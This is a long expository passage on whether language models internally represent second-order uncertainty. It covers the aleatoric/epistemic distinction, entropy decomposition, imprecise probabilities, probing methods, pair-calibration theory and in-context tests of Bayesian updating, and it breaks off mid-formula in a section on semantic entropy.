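# Do Language Models Internally Represent Uncertainty About Their Own Uncertainty?

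## What is uncertainty about uncertainty?

Second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about uncertainty, is doubt about which probabilities are right. Two coins show how it differs from ordinary uncertainty. Somebody has tossed the first a million times and got heads half the time, while the second came out of a magician's drawer and may favour either side by any amount. With nothing else to go on, heads should get a probability of 0.5 for both coins. The tested coin's real tendency is close to 0.5, but for the magician's coin 0.5 is an average over all the biases it might have, and its real tendency could be 0.1 or 0.9.

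Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) work through this pair formally in their survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They label every possible coin by its chance of heads, a number between 0 and 1. Knowing that a coin is fair puts all belief on the value 1/2, while complete ignorance spreads belief evenly over the whole range. The prediction for the next toss is the average chance of heads under that belief. This average is exactly 1/2 in both cases, so it hides the difference between them until the coins are tossed. After ten heads in a row, the predicted chance of heads is still 0.5 for the coin known to be fair, but the belief that started evenly spread now gives 11/12, about 0.92.

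A language model is a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or word-piece). Both situations arise for it. Asked how a fair coin will land, it should split its probability evenly between heads and tails. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's other example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A model with no information about the word should also split evenly, although a dictionary would settle the question. The output probabilities could be identical in the two cases. Whether anything inside the model differs between them is a separate question from whether the model's statements about its own uncertainty come from that difference.

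First-order uncertainty is the spread of a model's probability over the possible answers. Second-order uncertainty is doubt about which spread is right. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain however much one learned, because the question or the world leaves several answers open. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so learning more would reduce it. The words come from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025, *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*).

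The first-order/second-order distinction overlaps with the aleatoric/epistemic one, but they are not the same. A wide spread over answers can be aleatoric, epistemic, or a mixture. Doubt about the spread is normally epistemic, and it can be large or small whatever the spread looks like. For example, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, but quite unsure of an estimate of 20% based on little data. Usage also varies. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses "first-order" only for randomness in the question that the model cannot reduce, which is aleatoric uncertainty in the sense given above, and "second-order" for all other uncertainty.

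### Splitting entropy into two parts

The usual way to put numbers on the difference starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits, it is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

with the sum running over the possible answers y. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers share it equally.

Now suppose there are several predictors instead of one, each a plausible reading of the same training data. Averaging their predictions gives a single set of probabilities, and the entropy of that average splits exactly into two terms:

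H[y | x] = E_θ H[y | x, θ] + I[y; θ | x].

Here x is the question and θ identifies one predictor. The left side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy, E_θ H, is the average uncertainty within each predictor, and is the conventional measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information, I, is how much we would learn about which predictor was right if we learned the true answer. It is large when the predictors disagree and zero when they all give the same probabilities, and is the conventional measure of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit the scheme to Depeweg and colleagues. With a finite group of predictors, one computes I by subtracting the average of their separate entropies from the total.

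Two predictors that both give 50/50 have the same average prediction as two that give 99/1 and 1/99, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit for either pair. In the first pair, each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so none of the total comes from disagreement. In the second, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits (0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.644), so about 0.92 bits come from disagreement. The magician's coin can be treated the same way, with one predictor for every possible chance of heads.

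| Predictors | Average prediction | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Disagreement (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One says 99/1, the other 1/99 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Every chance of heads from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 50/50 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

The last row is a bit odd because complete ignorance about the coin scores far lower on disagreement than a belief narrowed to two candidates. One of the disputes described below stems from this.

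The same loss of information happens with language models. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, fine-tune several adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model whose other weights stay frozen. They point out that five adapters that each favour a different answer can have the same average prediction as five that all give the same hedged one. The formula requires the separate predictions, but a language model in ordinary use is one predictor with one output. Building a group of models is one way to estimate the missing term, though the estimate may not be accurate.

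### Ignorance and indifference

The worry that one number cannot convey both pieces of information is much older than machine learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, for whom not knowing the chances of some events and knowing those chances to be equal were "two quite different states of knowledge". The standard reply is to represent ignorance by a uniform distribution, which gives every possibility the same weight. But a distribution that is uniform over one description of a quantity may not be uniform over another. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 centimetres, so its volume is between 1 and 8 cubic centimetres. A uniform distribution over the side puts half the probability on volumes below 3.4 cubic centimetres, which favours smaller volumes even though we have no evidence for them.

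Another approach represents a state of belief as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. The lowest and highest values that members give a claim are its lower and upper probabilities, and together they form a probability interval. The interval is the single point 0.5 for the tested coin and the full range from 0 to 1 for the magician's coin.

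The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* sketches the work of three recurring figures in the history of this idea. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, so that neither is greater and they are not equal. Keynes thought of probability as a logical relation between propositions, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted sets of probabilities. Isaac Levi, writing from the 1970s on, held that it is sometimes rational to decline to give a definite probability. He thought this need not reflect confusion about one's own opinions, since it can follow from a "very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support a number. Peter Walley's 1991 book built a full statistical theory on lower and upper probabilities and is largely responsible for the name "imprecise probability".

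The best-known argument for using sets of probabilities comes from an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". Someone maximising expected winnings with precise probabilities couldn't have both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. The choices make sense with a set of probabilities, because red has a chance of exactly 1/3 while blue could have any chance from 0 to 2/3, and both preferred bets are the ones with known odds.

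Behaviour can also distinguish indifference from indecision, at least in principle, which is useful when the subject is a machine. Someone who is indifferent between two bets will choose whichever one gains an extra penny, while someone who cannot compare them may well remain undecided even with the extra penny.

None of this requires anyone to use intervals. The encyclopedia reports an objection from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who use only precise probabilities to explain the Ellsberg choices as a habit of suspecting whoever offers the bet. Richard Jeffrey was content to use a uniform distribution as a precise description of his own uncertainty. A Bayesian can also keep the information by keeping the full distribution over the coin's possible chances instead of averaging it. Sets and second-order distributions are rival ways of recording this information, which the single averaged number leaves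 out.

Intervals also lose information, because a wide interval shows that knowledge is missing but not what is missing. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982) illustrate this with three tennis matches. In the first, the players are known to be evenly matched. In the second, nothing is known about either player. In the third, one player is known to be far better, but not which one. These correspond, in order, to the rows of the table above for agreement on 50/50, the magician's coin, and the split between 99/1 and 1/99. The interval is narrow for the first match and very wide for the other two, so it easily separates the first from the others but barely separates the second from the third. Levi's version makes this worse because he required the set to include every weighted average of its members, which makes 50/50 a possibility again for the third match.

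The encyclopedia also distinguishes between a belief, the process of eliciting it, and a person's introspective access to it. I. J. Good often gets credit for a "black box" picture, in which the mind holds a precise probability that the person can access only imperfectly. Levi instead described a belief that is itself indefinite, however well the person can inspect it. Either could lead someone to give a wide interval. The same ambiguity arises when Yang and colleagues prompt language models for lower and upper probabilities. A wide interval might reflect an indefinite internal state, or a precise one that the model reports badly.

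### The disputed line between aleatoric and epistemic

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear in practice than the coin examples suggest, because whether more knowledge would remove an uncertainty depends on what one is allowed to learn. A coin toss is the textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty, yet someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example from machine learning, in which two classes of data points overlap when a classifier sees only one feature of each point. No number of further examples will separate the classes, but adding a second feature will. They conclude that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have a meaning only relative to a setting, which consists of the inputs, the outputs, the available hypotheses and the process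 that generates the data.

The hypotheses under consideration complicate the classification of uncertainty as much as the inputs do. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they collect. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe one school that calls this error aleatoric uncertainty because no other straight line would reduce it, and another that does not because a curve would.

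Their more damaging example is a learner that has narrowed a yes/no question down to two hypotheses, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. If epistemic uncertainty is measured by disagreement between hypotheses, the learner's is as high as it can be. Wimmer and colleagues developed an approach from axioms that ties epistemic uncertainty to the range of hypotheses not yet ruled out. Under that approach, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, and the evenly spread belief has the maximum. This is the oddity in the last row of the table. A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, and the example doesn't give enough information to apply that measure.

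Kirchhof and colleagues also cite evidence from practice. Mucsányi and colleagues compared many methods that produce separate aleatoric and epistemic scores, and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two scores, including for an ensemble of image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These correlations mean that a score's label is weak evidence of what the score measures. They don't show that the two kinds of uncertainty are the same, because estimators of distinct quantities can be correlated.

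Conversation further blurs the distinction between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty. If someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question has several correct answers, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the person means. By one count that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, are ambiguous.

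In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use these two terms for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" has referred to four that can all differ: the entropy a model would still have after unlimited data, the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, and the expected entropy in the formula above. They also argue that the terms of the decomposition only estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove or leave. Even in very simple models where they could do the inference exactly, these estimates were often poor when data was scarce. They propose starting instead from a decision and how bad each mistake would be. Once someone also specifies the learning method and how new data will arrive, the split into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined.

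Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the complaint with a small example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and inputs come in two types. For type A the label is a fair coin flip independent of the hidden bit, and for type B the label equals the hidden bit. All the training data is type A, but the label to be predicted is for a type B input. The total uncertainty about that label is 1 bit. All of it is mutual information between the label and the hidden bit, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label, so the usual measure counts it as entirely epistemic. Yet more type A data would never reduce it, while a single type B example would remove it completely.

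So "epistemic" cannot mean both the mutual-information term and the uncertainty that more training data removes. One can answer that some data could, in principle, have reduced the uncertainty. Young replies that this gives up the original definition and makes reducibility depend on which data one may collect, which was Young's original point. A language model is in much the same position when nobody has ever written down a fact. Another trillion words of web text won't reduce its uncertainty about that fact, although a single observation of the world might.

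The critics have shown, I think it is fair to put it, less than the end of the distinction.

 

The contrast between the two coins still holds despite all these arguments, as long as we fix the wording of the question, the model, and the kind of information that counts as more knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues accept the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" on roughly that condition, asking authors to define them and say what they are for. When researchers sort the questions in a language model experiment into these two categories, the result depends on such choices, and a different choice could move some questions from one category to the other.

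### Two meanings of "second-order"

Second-order uncertainty is easy to confuse with "second-order confidence", which some papers use to mean a model's judgement of how likely its own answer is to be correct. For example, a model that has answered "heads" might judge how likely "heads" is to be correct. Second-order uncertainty is doubt about a probability rather than a judgement about an answer.

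Someone who calls "heads" should think the call has a 0.5 chance of being right for both the tested coin and the magician's coin, but should have no doubt about the probability of heads for the tested coin and a lot of doubt for the magician's. A model could therefore be excellent at predicting its own mistakes without representing the difference between an open question and a gap in its knowledge. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction, using "uncertainty" for the spread of a model's predictive state and "confidence" for its belief that its prediction is correct.

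From here on, "second-order uncertainty" means only doubt about which probabilities are right. "Self-evaluation signal" means an internal judgement that a model makes of its own answer using more than its output probabilities, even if the original paper calls it something else.

### Looking inside a model

Most of the evidence comes from a few techniques for reading and altering a model's internal computation. A language model turns each token into a long vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vector and adds it. The vector at each layer is the token's hidden state, and the running sum across layers is the residual stream. A final step converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token (Liang et al.).

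A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's hidden states. Researchers run the model on questions with known labels (for example, "the model can answer this" or "it cannot"), save the hidden states, and train the classifier to predict the labels. They then test it on questions it has not seen. Success shows that the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label. However, the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned some other difference between the two groups of questions, such as topic or wording.

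Steering tests whether a direction in the space of hidden states affects behaviour. Researchers choose a direction, often the difference between the averages of two groups of hidden states, and add a multiple of it while the model runs. If the model then hedges more or declines to answer, the direction has some influence on hedging. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a good experiment compares the result with the effect of random vectors of the same size.

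Patching is a more targeted method, in which researchers run the model on two different prompts and copy the hidden state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, that hidden state carries at least part of what made the outputs differ. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows roughly where the effect comes from.

The most common metric in these studies is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a score can have an excellent AUROC even if its values make no sense as probabilities.

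### Three tests for a separate representation

To show that a model represents second-order uncertainty, and not only the spread of its answers, researchers would first need to decode the difference while holding first-order uncertainty fixed. They would collect questions on which the model's probabilities are equally spread, some because the question is open and some because the model lacks the knowledge, and test whether a probe on the hidden states can tell the two kinds apart. If the spread weren't matched, the probe could succeed by reading the spread alone. The wording needs matching too, because a probe could also succeed by detecting a word like "coin" that appears mainly in one kind of question.

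The model should also use the difference between missing knowledge and an open question to choose its response. It should look something up when it lacks knowledge, and give several answers or ask what the person meant when the question is open. If steering or patching the decoded state shifts the model from one kind of response to the other, while its probabilities over the answers stay about the same, then the state affects how the model responds. If nothing changes, the probe has decoded information that the model doesn't use.

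The last test is whether a model's report about its internal state is grounded, meaning that the state causes the report, so changing the state changes the report. A confabulated report is a plausible statement that the model produces from other cues. Both kinds of report can have the same wording. People often write that they don't know obscure dates, and a model could learn to say this about obscure dates without using any information about its own knowledge. Kirchhof and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they ask that the possibilities a model lists reflect its internal belief state rather than lists common in similar training examples. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of report a model is giving, so researchers have to change the internal state while keeping the question the same and check whether the report changes accordingly.

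## Where could it be, if the output is a single distribution?

If a language model gives "heads" and "tails" 0.5 each, no calculation on those two numbers can show whether the prompt described the tested coin or the magician's coin. *BayesBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models update on evidence, has this limit in its coin task. It shows a model a series of flips and records the probability the model gives to heads on the next flip. That probability can reveal the average of a belief about the coin's bias, but not how spread out the belief is.

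The information could still exist, for two reasons. First, the model computes the probabilities in many stages, and earlier stages may contain information that the final probabilities leave out. Second, language models predict sequences, and the right prediction for a second answer depends on how much doubt there was about the probabilities for the first.

### What the output drops

Inside each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each of these components adds its own update to the residual stream. Liang and colleagues put four observable things in order: these updates, the hidden state they add up to, the token probabilities that the model's final step computes from that state, and the probabilities over meanings that come from grouping whole answers that mean the same thing.

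Each of these determines the next but can't be recovered from it. Many different sets of updates have the same sum. The final step normalises the hidden state, so doubling the vector's length leaves the probabilities unchanged. Grouping by meaning ignores wording, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as one answer. Any uncertainty score that a researcher can compute from the output could therefore also be computed from the hidden state, but some scores may require the hidden state.

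Liang and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a maths question, the model's sampled answers are wrong but agree with one another, so semantic entropy (the entropy of the answers after grouping them by meaning) is low. But the hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question the mismatch is reversed, with token probabilities spread over many phrasings of a single stance. The maths example suggests that a hidden state can look uncertain when output variance is low. It is only one example from a very small model, and it doesn't show whether that uncertainty is about missing knowledge.

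The ordering doesn't show that the hidden states represent the model's uncertainty. By the same reasoning, the prompt carries at least as much information as the hidden states, because the prompt and the model's weights together determine them, but that doesn't mean the prompt represents the model's uncertainty. The information must also be in a form that a simple probe, or the model's own later layers, can use. Liang and colleagues also make this distinction and note that their ordering concerns only the information available.

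Researchers usually assume that the last step preserves nearly everything about the final hidden state except its length, because the output contains many thousands of probabilities, not just two. Two prompts could give "heads" and "tails" almost exactly 0.5 each and still differ in the tiny probabilities of words like "unknown" or "either". So a researcher who records only the probabilities of the answers discards much more information than the model's final step does. Earlier layers may hold more information that is missing from the output, since a later update can cancel an earlier one.

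Liang and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, to measure how much the inner observations help. They started with features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, hidden states and component updates in turn. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.884, then 0.908, then 0.910. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose from 0.882 to 0.900 overall. The largest gain was on PopQA, another set of factual questions, where adding hidden states raised AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.929 to 0.965. Hidden states helped most with errors that the model made confidently.

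They also split the final hidden state into a part that strongly affects the output and a part that barely affects it. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but combining it with the first part barely improved the prediction. So the final hidden state doesn't seem to hold much information about correctness that the output lacks.

But the spread of a model's answers already predicts well whether it is right, which leaves little for hidden states to add. Small gains in predicting correctness therefore don't rule out large gains in predicting second-order uncertainty, which the spread may not predict at all.

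### Predicting two answers instead of one

Suppose a model has to predict two tosses of the same coin. If it knows the coin is fair, seeing the first toss should not change its prediction for the second. If it knows only that the coin lands heads either 99% or 1% of the time, with equal chances, a first toss of heads means the coin almost certainly favors heads, and the probability of heads on the second toss should rise from 0.5 to 0.98. In both cases the model should predict the first toss the same way, but the result should change its next prediction only in the second case.

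Covariance puts a number on this dependence. For two tosses, it is the probability that both are heads minus the product of the separate probabilities of heads. Call the coin's true chance of heads b. Once b is fixed, the tosses are independent, so the chance of two heads is b². Averaging over the possible values of b gives

covariance = E[b²] − (E[b])² = Var(b).

The covariance between the tosses therefore equals the variance of the unknown bias. For the 99/1 or 1/99 coin, the probability of two heads is (0.9801 + 0.0001)/2 = 0.4901, and subtracting 0.25 gives a covariance of 0.2401. The bias is always 0.49 away from its average, so its variance is 0.49², which is also 0.2401.

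| Coin | Heads on first toss | Heads on second toss, after a first head | Two heads | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Either 99/1 or 1/99 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for any set of answers. A calibrated model may treat many different inputs alike, but among those inputs each answer must occur as often as the model predicts. A model that gives every coin a 0.5 chance of heads can be calibrated either because all the coins are fair or because half favour heads, half favour tails, and it cannot tell them apart. To be second-order calibrated, a model must also correctly report how much the true probabilities vary among the inputs it treats alike.

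They prove that a model calibrated at predicting pairs of independent answers is also second-order calibrated. The probability it gives a single answer is the average of the true probabilities, and the covariance it predicts between two answers is the covariance of the true probabilities. Conversely, every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. A model that predicts pairs well enough must therefore carry this second-order information in its predictions, even if no one trained it to report uncertainty.

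Reading the information out takes two evaluations of the same answer y, one before the model has seen any answer and one after it has seen y:

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)].

For heads on the 99/1 or 1/99 coin, this is 0.5 × (0.9802 − 0.5), which is again 0.2401. Johnson and colleagues compare the procedure to letting a student peek at another student's answer, which helps only if the first student doesn't already know the answer. The variance also limits how wrong the probabilities can be. If a calibrated model gives many coins a 0.5 chance of heads with a variance of at most 0.0005, at least 95% of those coins have a true chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

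### Where the pairs come from

The theorem needs training data with two answers to each question, drawn independently from the true distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses X-rays to show why one answer isn't enough. In its example, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast for each scan in a group. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are yes and half are no in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, the labels disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

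They extend the result from pairs to any number of labels per input, and more labels give a more detailed picture of how the true probabilities vary. They also acknowledge that some settings can never supply more than one label. For example, a patient's health outcome happens once, so there is no second independent draw.

Repeating a single answer doesn't solve the problem. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the second answer in training is a copy of the first, the covariance measures total uncertainty. In the coin example, the model would learn that heads always follows heads. The probability of two heads would be 0.5 and the covariance 0.25 in every row of the table, including the fair coin's.

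Ordinary text probably contains both kinds of pair. A page that lists the results of many tosses, or many people's replies to one survey question, supplies something close to independent answers. But a news story that gives a date in its first paragraph usually repeats it later, and web pages copy from one another. A model trained on such text may learn to predict a repeated answer even when the first was a matter of chance. Researchers therefore need to test whether training on next-token prediction produces calibrated pairs for a particular kind of question.

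Johnson and colleagues avoided the problem by creating their own training data. They trained a transformer (the usual design for language models) with only 19 million parameters on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", each followed by two independently chosen true statements. Early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. The statements varied in style and content, so any one statement had a low probability even when the model knew the digit.

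Dividing a sentence's probability before the peek by its probability after the peek corrects for this. A ratio near 1 means that seeing the sentence made little difference. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the ratio was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.073 for a sentence spelling out "three". These are close to the one-in-two chance of guessing whether an unknown digit is even and the one-in-ten chance of guessing the digit itself. Filtering by this ratio let the model give more answers with a lower rate of false statements than filtering by probability or by grouping samples with the same meaning. The ratios weren't perfectly calibrated, though. Some exceeded 1, which should be impossible in theory, and malformed sentences occasionally produced ratios of about 10,000.

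The theorem is about predictions, not hidden states, so it does not by itself establish an internal representation. A model could give the right probability for a second answer by working out the revision only after the first answer appears in its prompt. Its hidden states would then not need to mark the coin as unfamiliar during the first prediction. The pair test can show that a model revises its predictions correctly, but finding out whether it already represented the coin as unfamiliar requires examining its hidden states from before the first answer appeared.

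### Putting a candidate answer in the prompt

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the peek, the in-context learning test, that can be run on an ordinary model without retraining it. They take a passage where the model is unsure of the next token and list its most likely candidates. For each candidate, they build a prompt containing the passage, the candidate, and the passage again. Before each copy of the passage, they put a special marker that normally separates documents. If the model becomes nearly certain of the next token, it has probably copied the candidate. They expected the model to copy more when it lacks knowledge than when the text could continue in many ways.

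A toy experiment showed that a transformer can learn this behaviour. Each question began with a bit that marked its type. For one type, the researchers chose the answer at random once and kept it fixed, so the model could memorise it. For the other, they drew a new random answer every time. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on prompts that sometimes contained the same question twice. In the examples they show, the model started out nearly evenly split on both types. Adding an answer to the prompt, even a wrong one, changed its prediction for the fixed-answer question but not for the random one.

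This is the contrast between the two coins, with first-order uncertainty held nearly equal. But the toy model's task was easy, because the repeated questions in training rewarded selective copying and the first bit labelled the type of question, a label that ordinary text doesn't have.

For real text, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They counted a small model's uncertainty as epistemic if the larger model was almost certain of the next token, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model was unsure too. They compared only tokens where the small model's entropy fell in a narrow range, so that its original entropy would be little help in telling the two kinds apart. The score was the lowest entropy that any of the hints produced.

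| Small model | Larger model | AUROC from original entropy | AUROC from the copying test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 0.52–0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 0.54–0.56 | 0.68–0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 70M, 410M and 1B | Pythia 12B | 0.54–0.60 | 0.53–0.54 |

The test works better than the original entropy for LLaMA, Meta's family of open-weight models, but is far from reliable. It fails completely for Pythia, a family of research models. Probes that the same researchers trained on hidden states did much better on this kind of label.

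In a separate comparison with LLaMA 7B and 30B, removing the marker between documents cut the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56, no better than using the original entropy. This is probably because text within a document often repeats itself, so without the marker the model copies the hint whatever kind of uncertainty it has. The marker makes the hint look like a separate document, which is closer to the second independent answer that the theorem requires. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the failure on Pythia may also be related to the marker.

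So copying can reflect a habit of repetition, and perhaps also deference to whatever the prompt contains. A failure to copy doesn't show that a model knows the answer, because it may ignore a hint that it finds implausible. The labels also group obscure facts with open questions, because the test counts the small model's uncertainty as aleatoric if neither model knows the answer. One could separate ignorance from habit by varying the source of the hint. A model that copies because it lacks knowledge should shift its predictions more toward an answer from a reference book than toward one from a random guesser, while a pure habit of repetition would produce the same shift for both.

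Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 with iterative prompting, which puts earlier answers into the prompt and measures how strongly later answers depend on them. Their reasoning matches the pair theorem. If a model already had the right probabilities, independent answers from it should show no such dependence. The method is open to the same objection about copying.

### Letting the model generate many answers

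The two coins can be told apart by whole sequences of tosses, which have more than two possible outcomes. If we ask a model many times to continue a record of tosses for 100 more, each continuation for the coin known to be fair should contain about half heads. For the 99/1 or 1/99 coin, about half the continuations should be nearly all heads and the rest nearly all tails. The average is 50% heads for both coins, but the spread between continuations shows the model's uncertainty about the bias.

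*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) shows that this reading is valid only if the model's predictions have the martingale property. This means that, given the same observed data, the probability of heads on the next toss must equal the probability of heads on a toss many steps later, averaged over everything the model might generate in between. The tosses a model generates contain no new evidence, so they shouldn't shift its predictions on average. If the property holds, each long continuation settles towards some frequency of heads, and the distribution of those frequencies across continuations plays the role of a Bayesian's belief about the coin's bias.

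They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiment, the prompt contained 50 tosses from a coin whose chance of heads was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the model generated 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the average drifted and whether the dependence between generated tosses changed with the distance between them. They then compared the results with 95% intervals from a Bayesian model. Most models stayed within the intervals over 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common over 100 tosses.

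Other data gave worse results. Every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on a list of patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words. Falck and colleagues also checked whether the spread between continuations shrank as the prompt contained more tosses, as second-order uncertainty should. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate and also did best on the martingale checks for coins.

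Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, meaning learning from examples in the prompt without changing the weights, is not Bayesian. That rules out exact Bayesian inference, but an approximate version could still carry useful information about uncertainty. They note that small errors accumulate over long sequences. If a model had a 1% chance of deviating from Bayesian inference at each toss, it would do so in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. They therefore give more weight to short sequences, on which the coin results were mostly good.

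Other researchers see similar behaviour as closer to Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi et al., 2025) accepts that transformers systematically violate the martingale property but defends a Bayesian description of their average behaviour. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona et al., 2025) finds that models given biased coin flips broadly update as a Bayesian would, and that most of the error comes from poor starting beliefs rather than the updates.

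They also found that flips in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, which is less encouraging for the pair test. Someone who has been told a coin's bias, and trusts the statement, should barely react to a few flips. A model that reacts strongly would appear, on the pair test, not to know a bias stated in its prompt, though its reaction might be reasonable if the flips cast doubt on the statement. In *BayesBench*, larger models often pushed their predictions too close to 0 or 1 as flips accumulated, and smaller ones often stayed too close to the middle. Either error would distort an estimate of second-order uncertainty based on how far a model revises its predictions.

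Coin flips are also unlike the questions people usually ask. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one response, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

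A stable average also doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from an open question. Suppose a model is evenly split between A and B. If it treats the question as having one right answer that it doesn't know, it should write A on every line in half of its lists and B on every line in the other half. If it treats both answers as acceptable, it should mix them within each list. The average is 50/50 throughout in both cases, and only the spread between lists differs. That spread may be hard to interpret because the instructions included a sample list of mixed letters to show the format. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the sample affected the model's reasoning, but a model that imitated it would produce mixed lists for both kinds of question.

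## Do hidden states encode how much the answers would vary?

Researchers can first ask whether a model represents how much its answers would differ if it got the same question many times, which is simpler than doubt about its probabilities. They can measure this variation from the model's outputs, usually as semantic entropy, and then test whether a probe can predict it from the hidden states.

### Turning ten answers into one number

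Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy because differences in wording inflate ordinary entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, but merging the two that mean Paris gives 0.33. (Both figures are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

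The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. An algorithm then sorts them into groups. Two answers go together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. A second language model makes this judgement, and it sees the question as well as the answers because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups,

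SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x),

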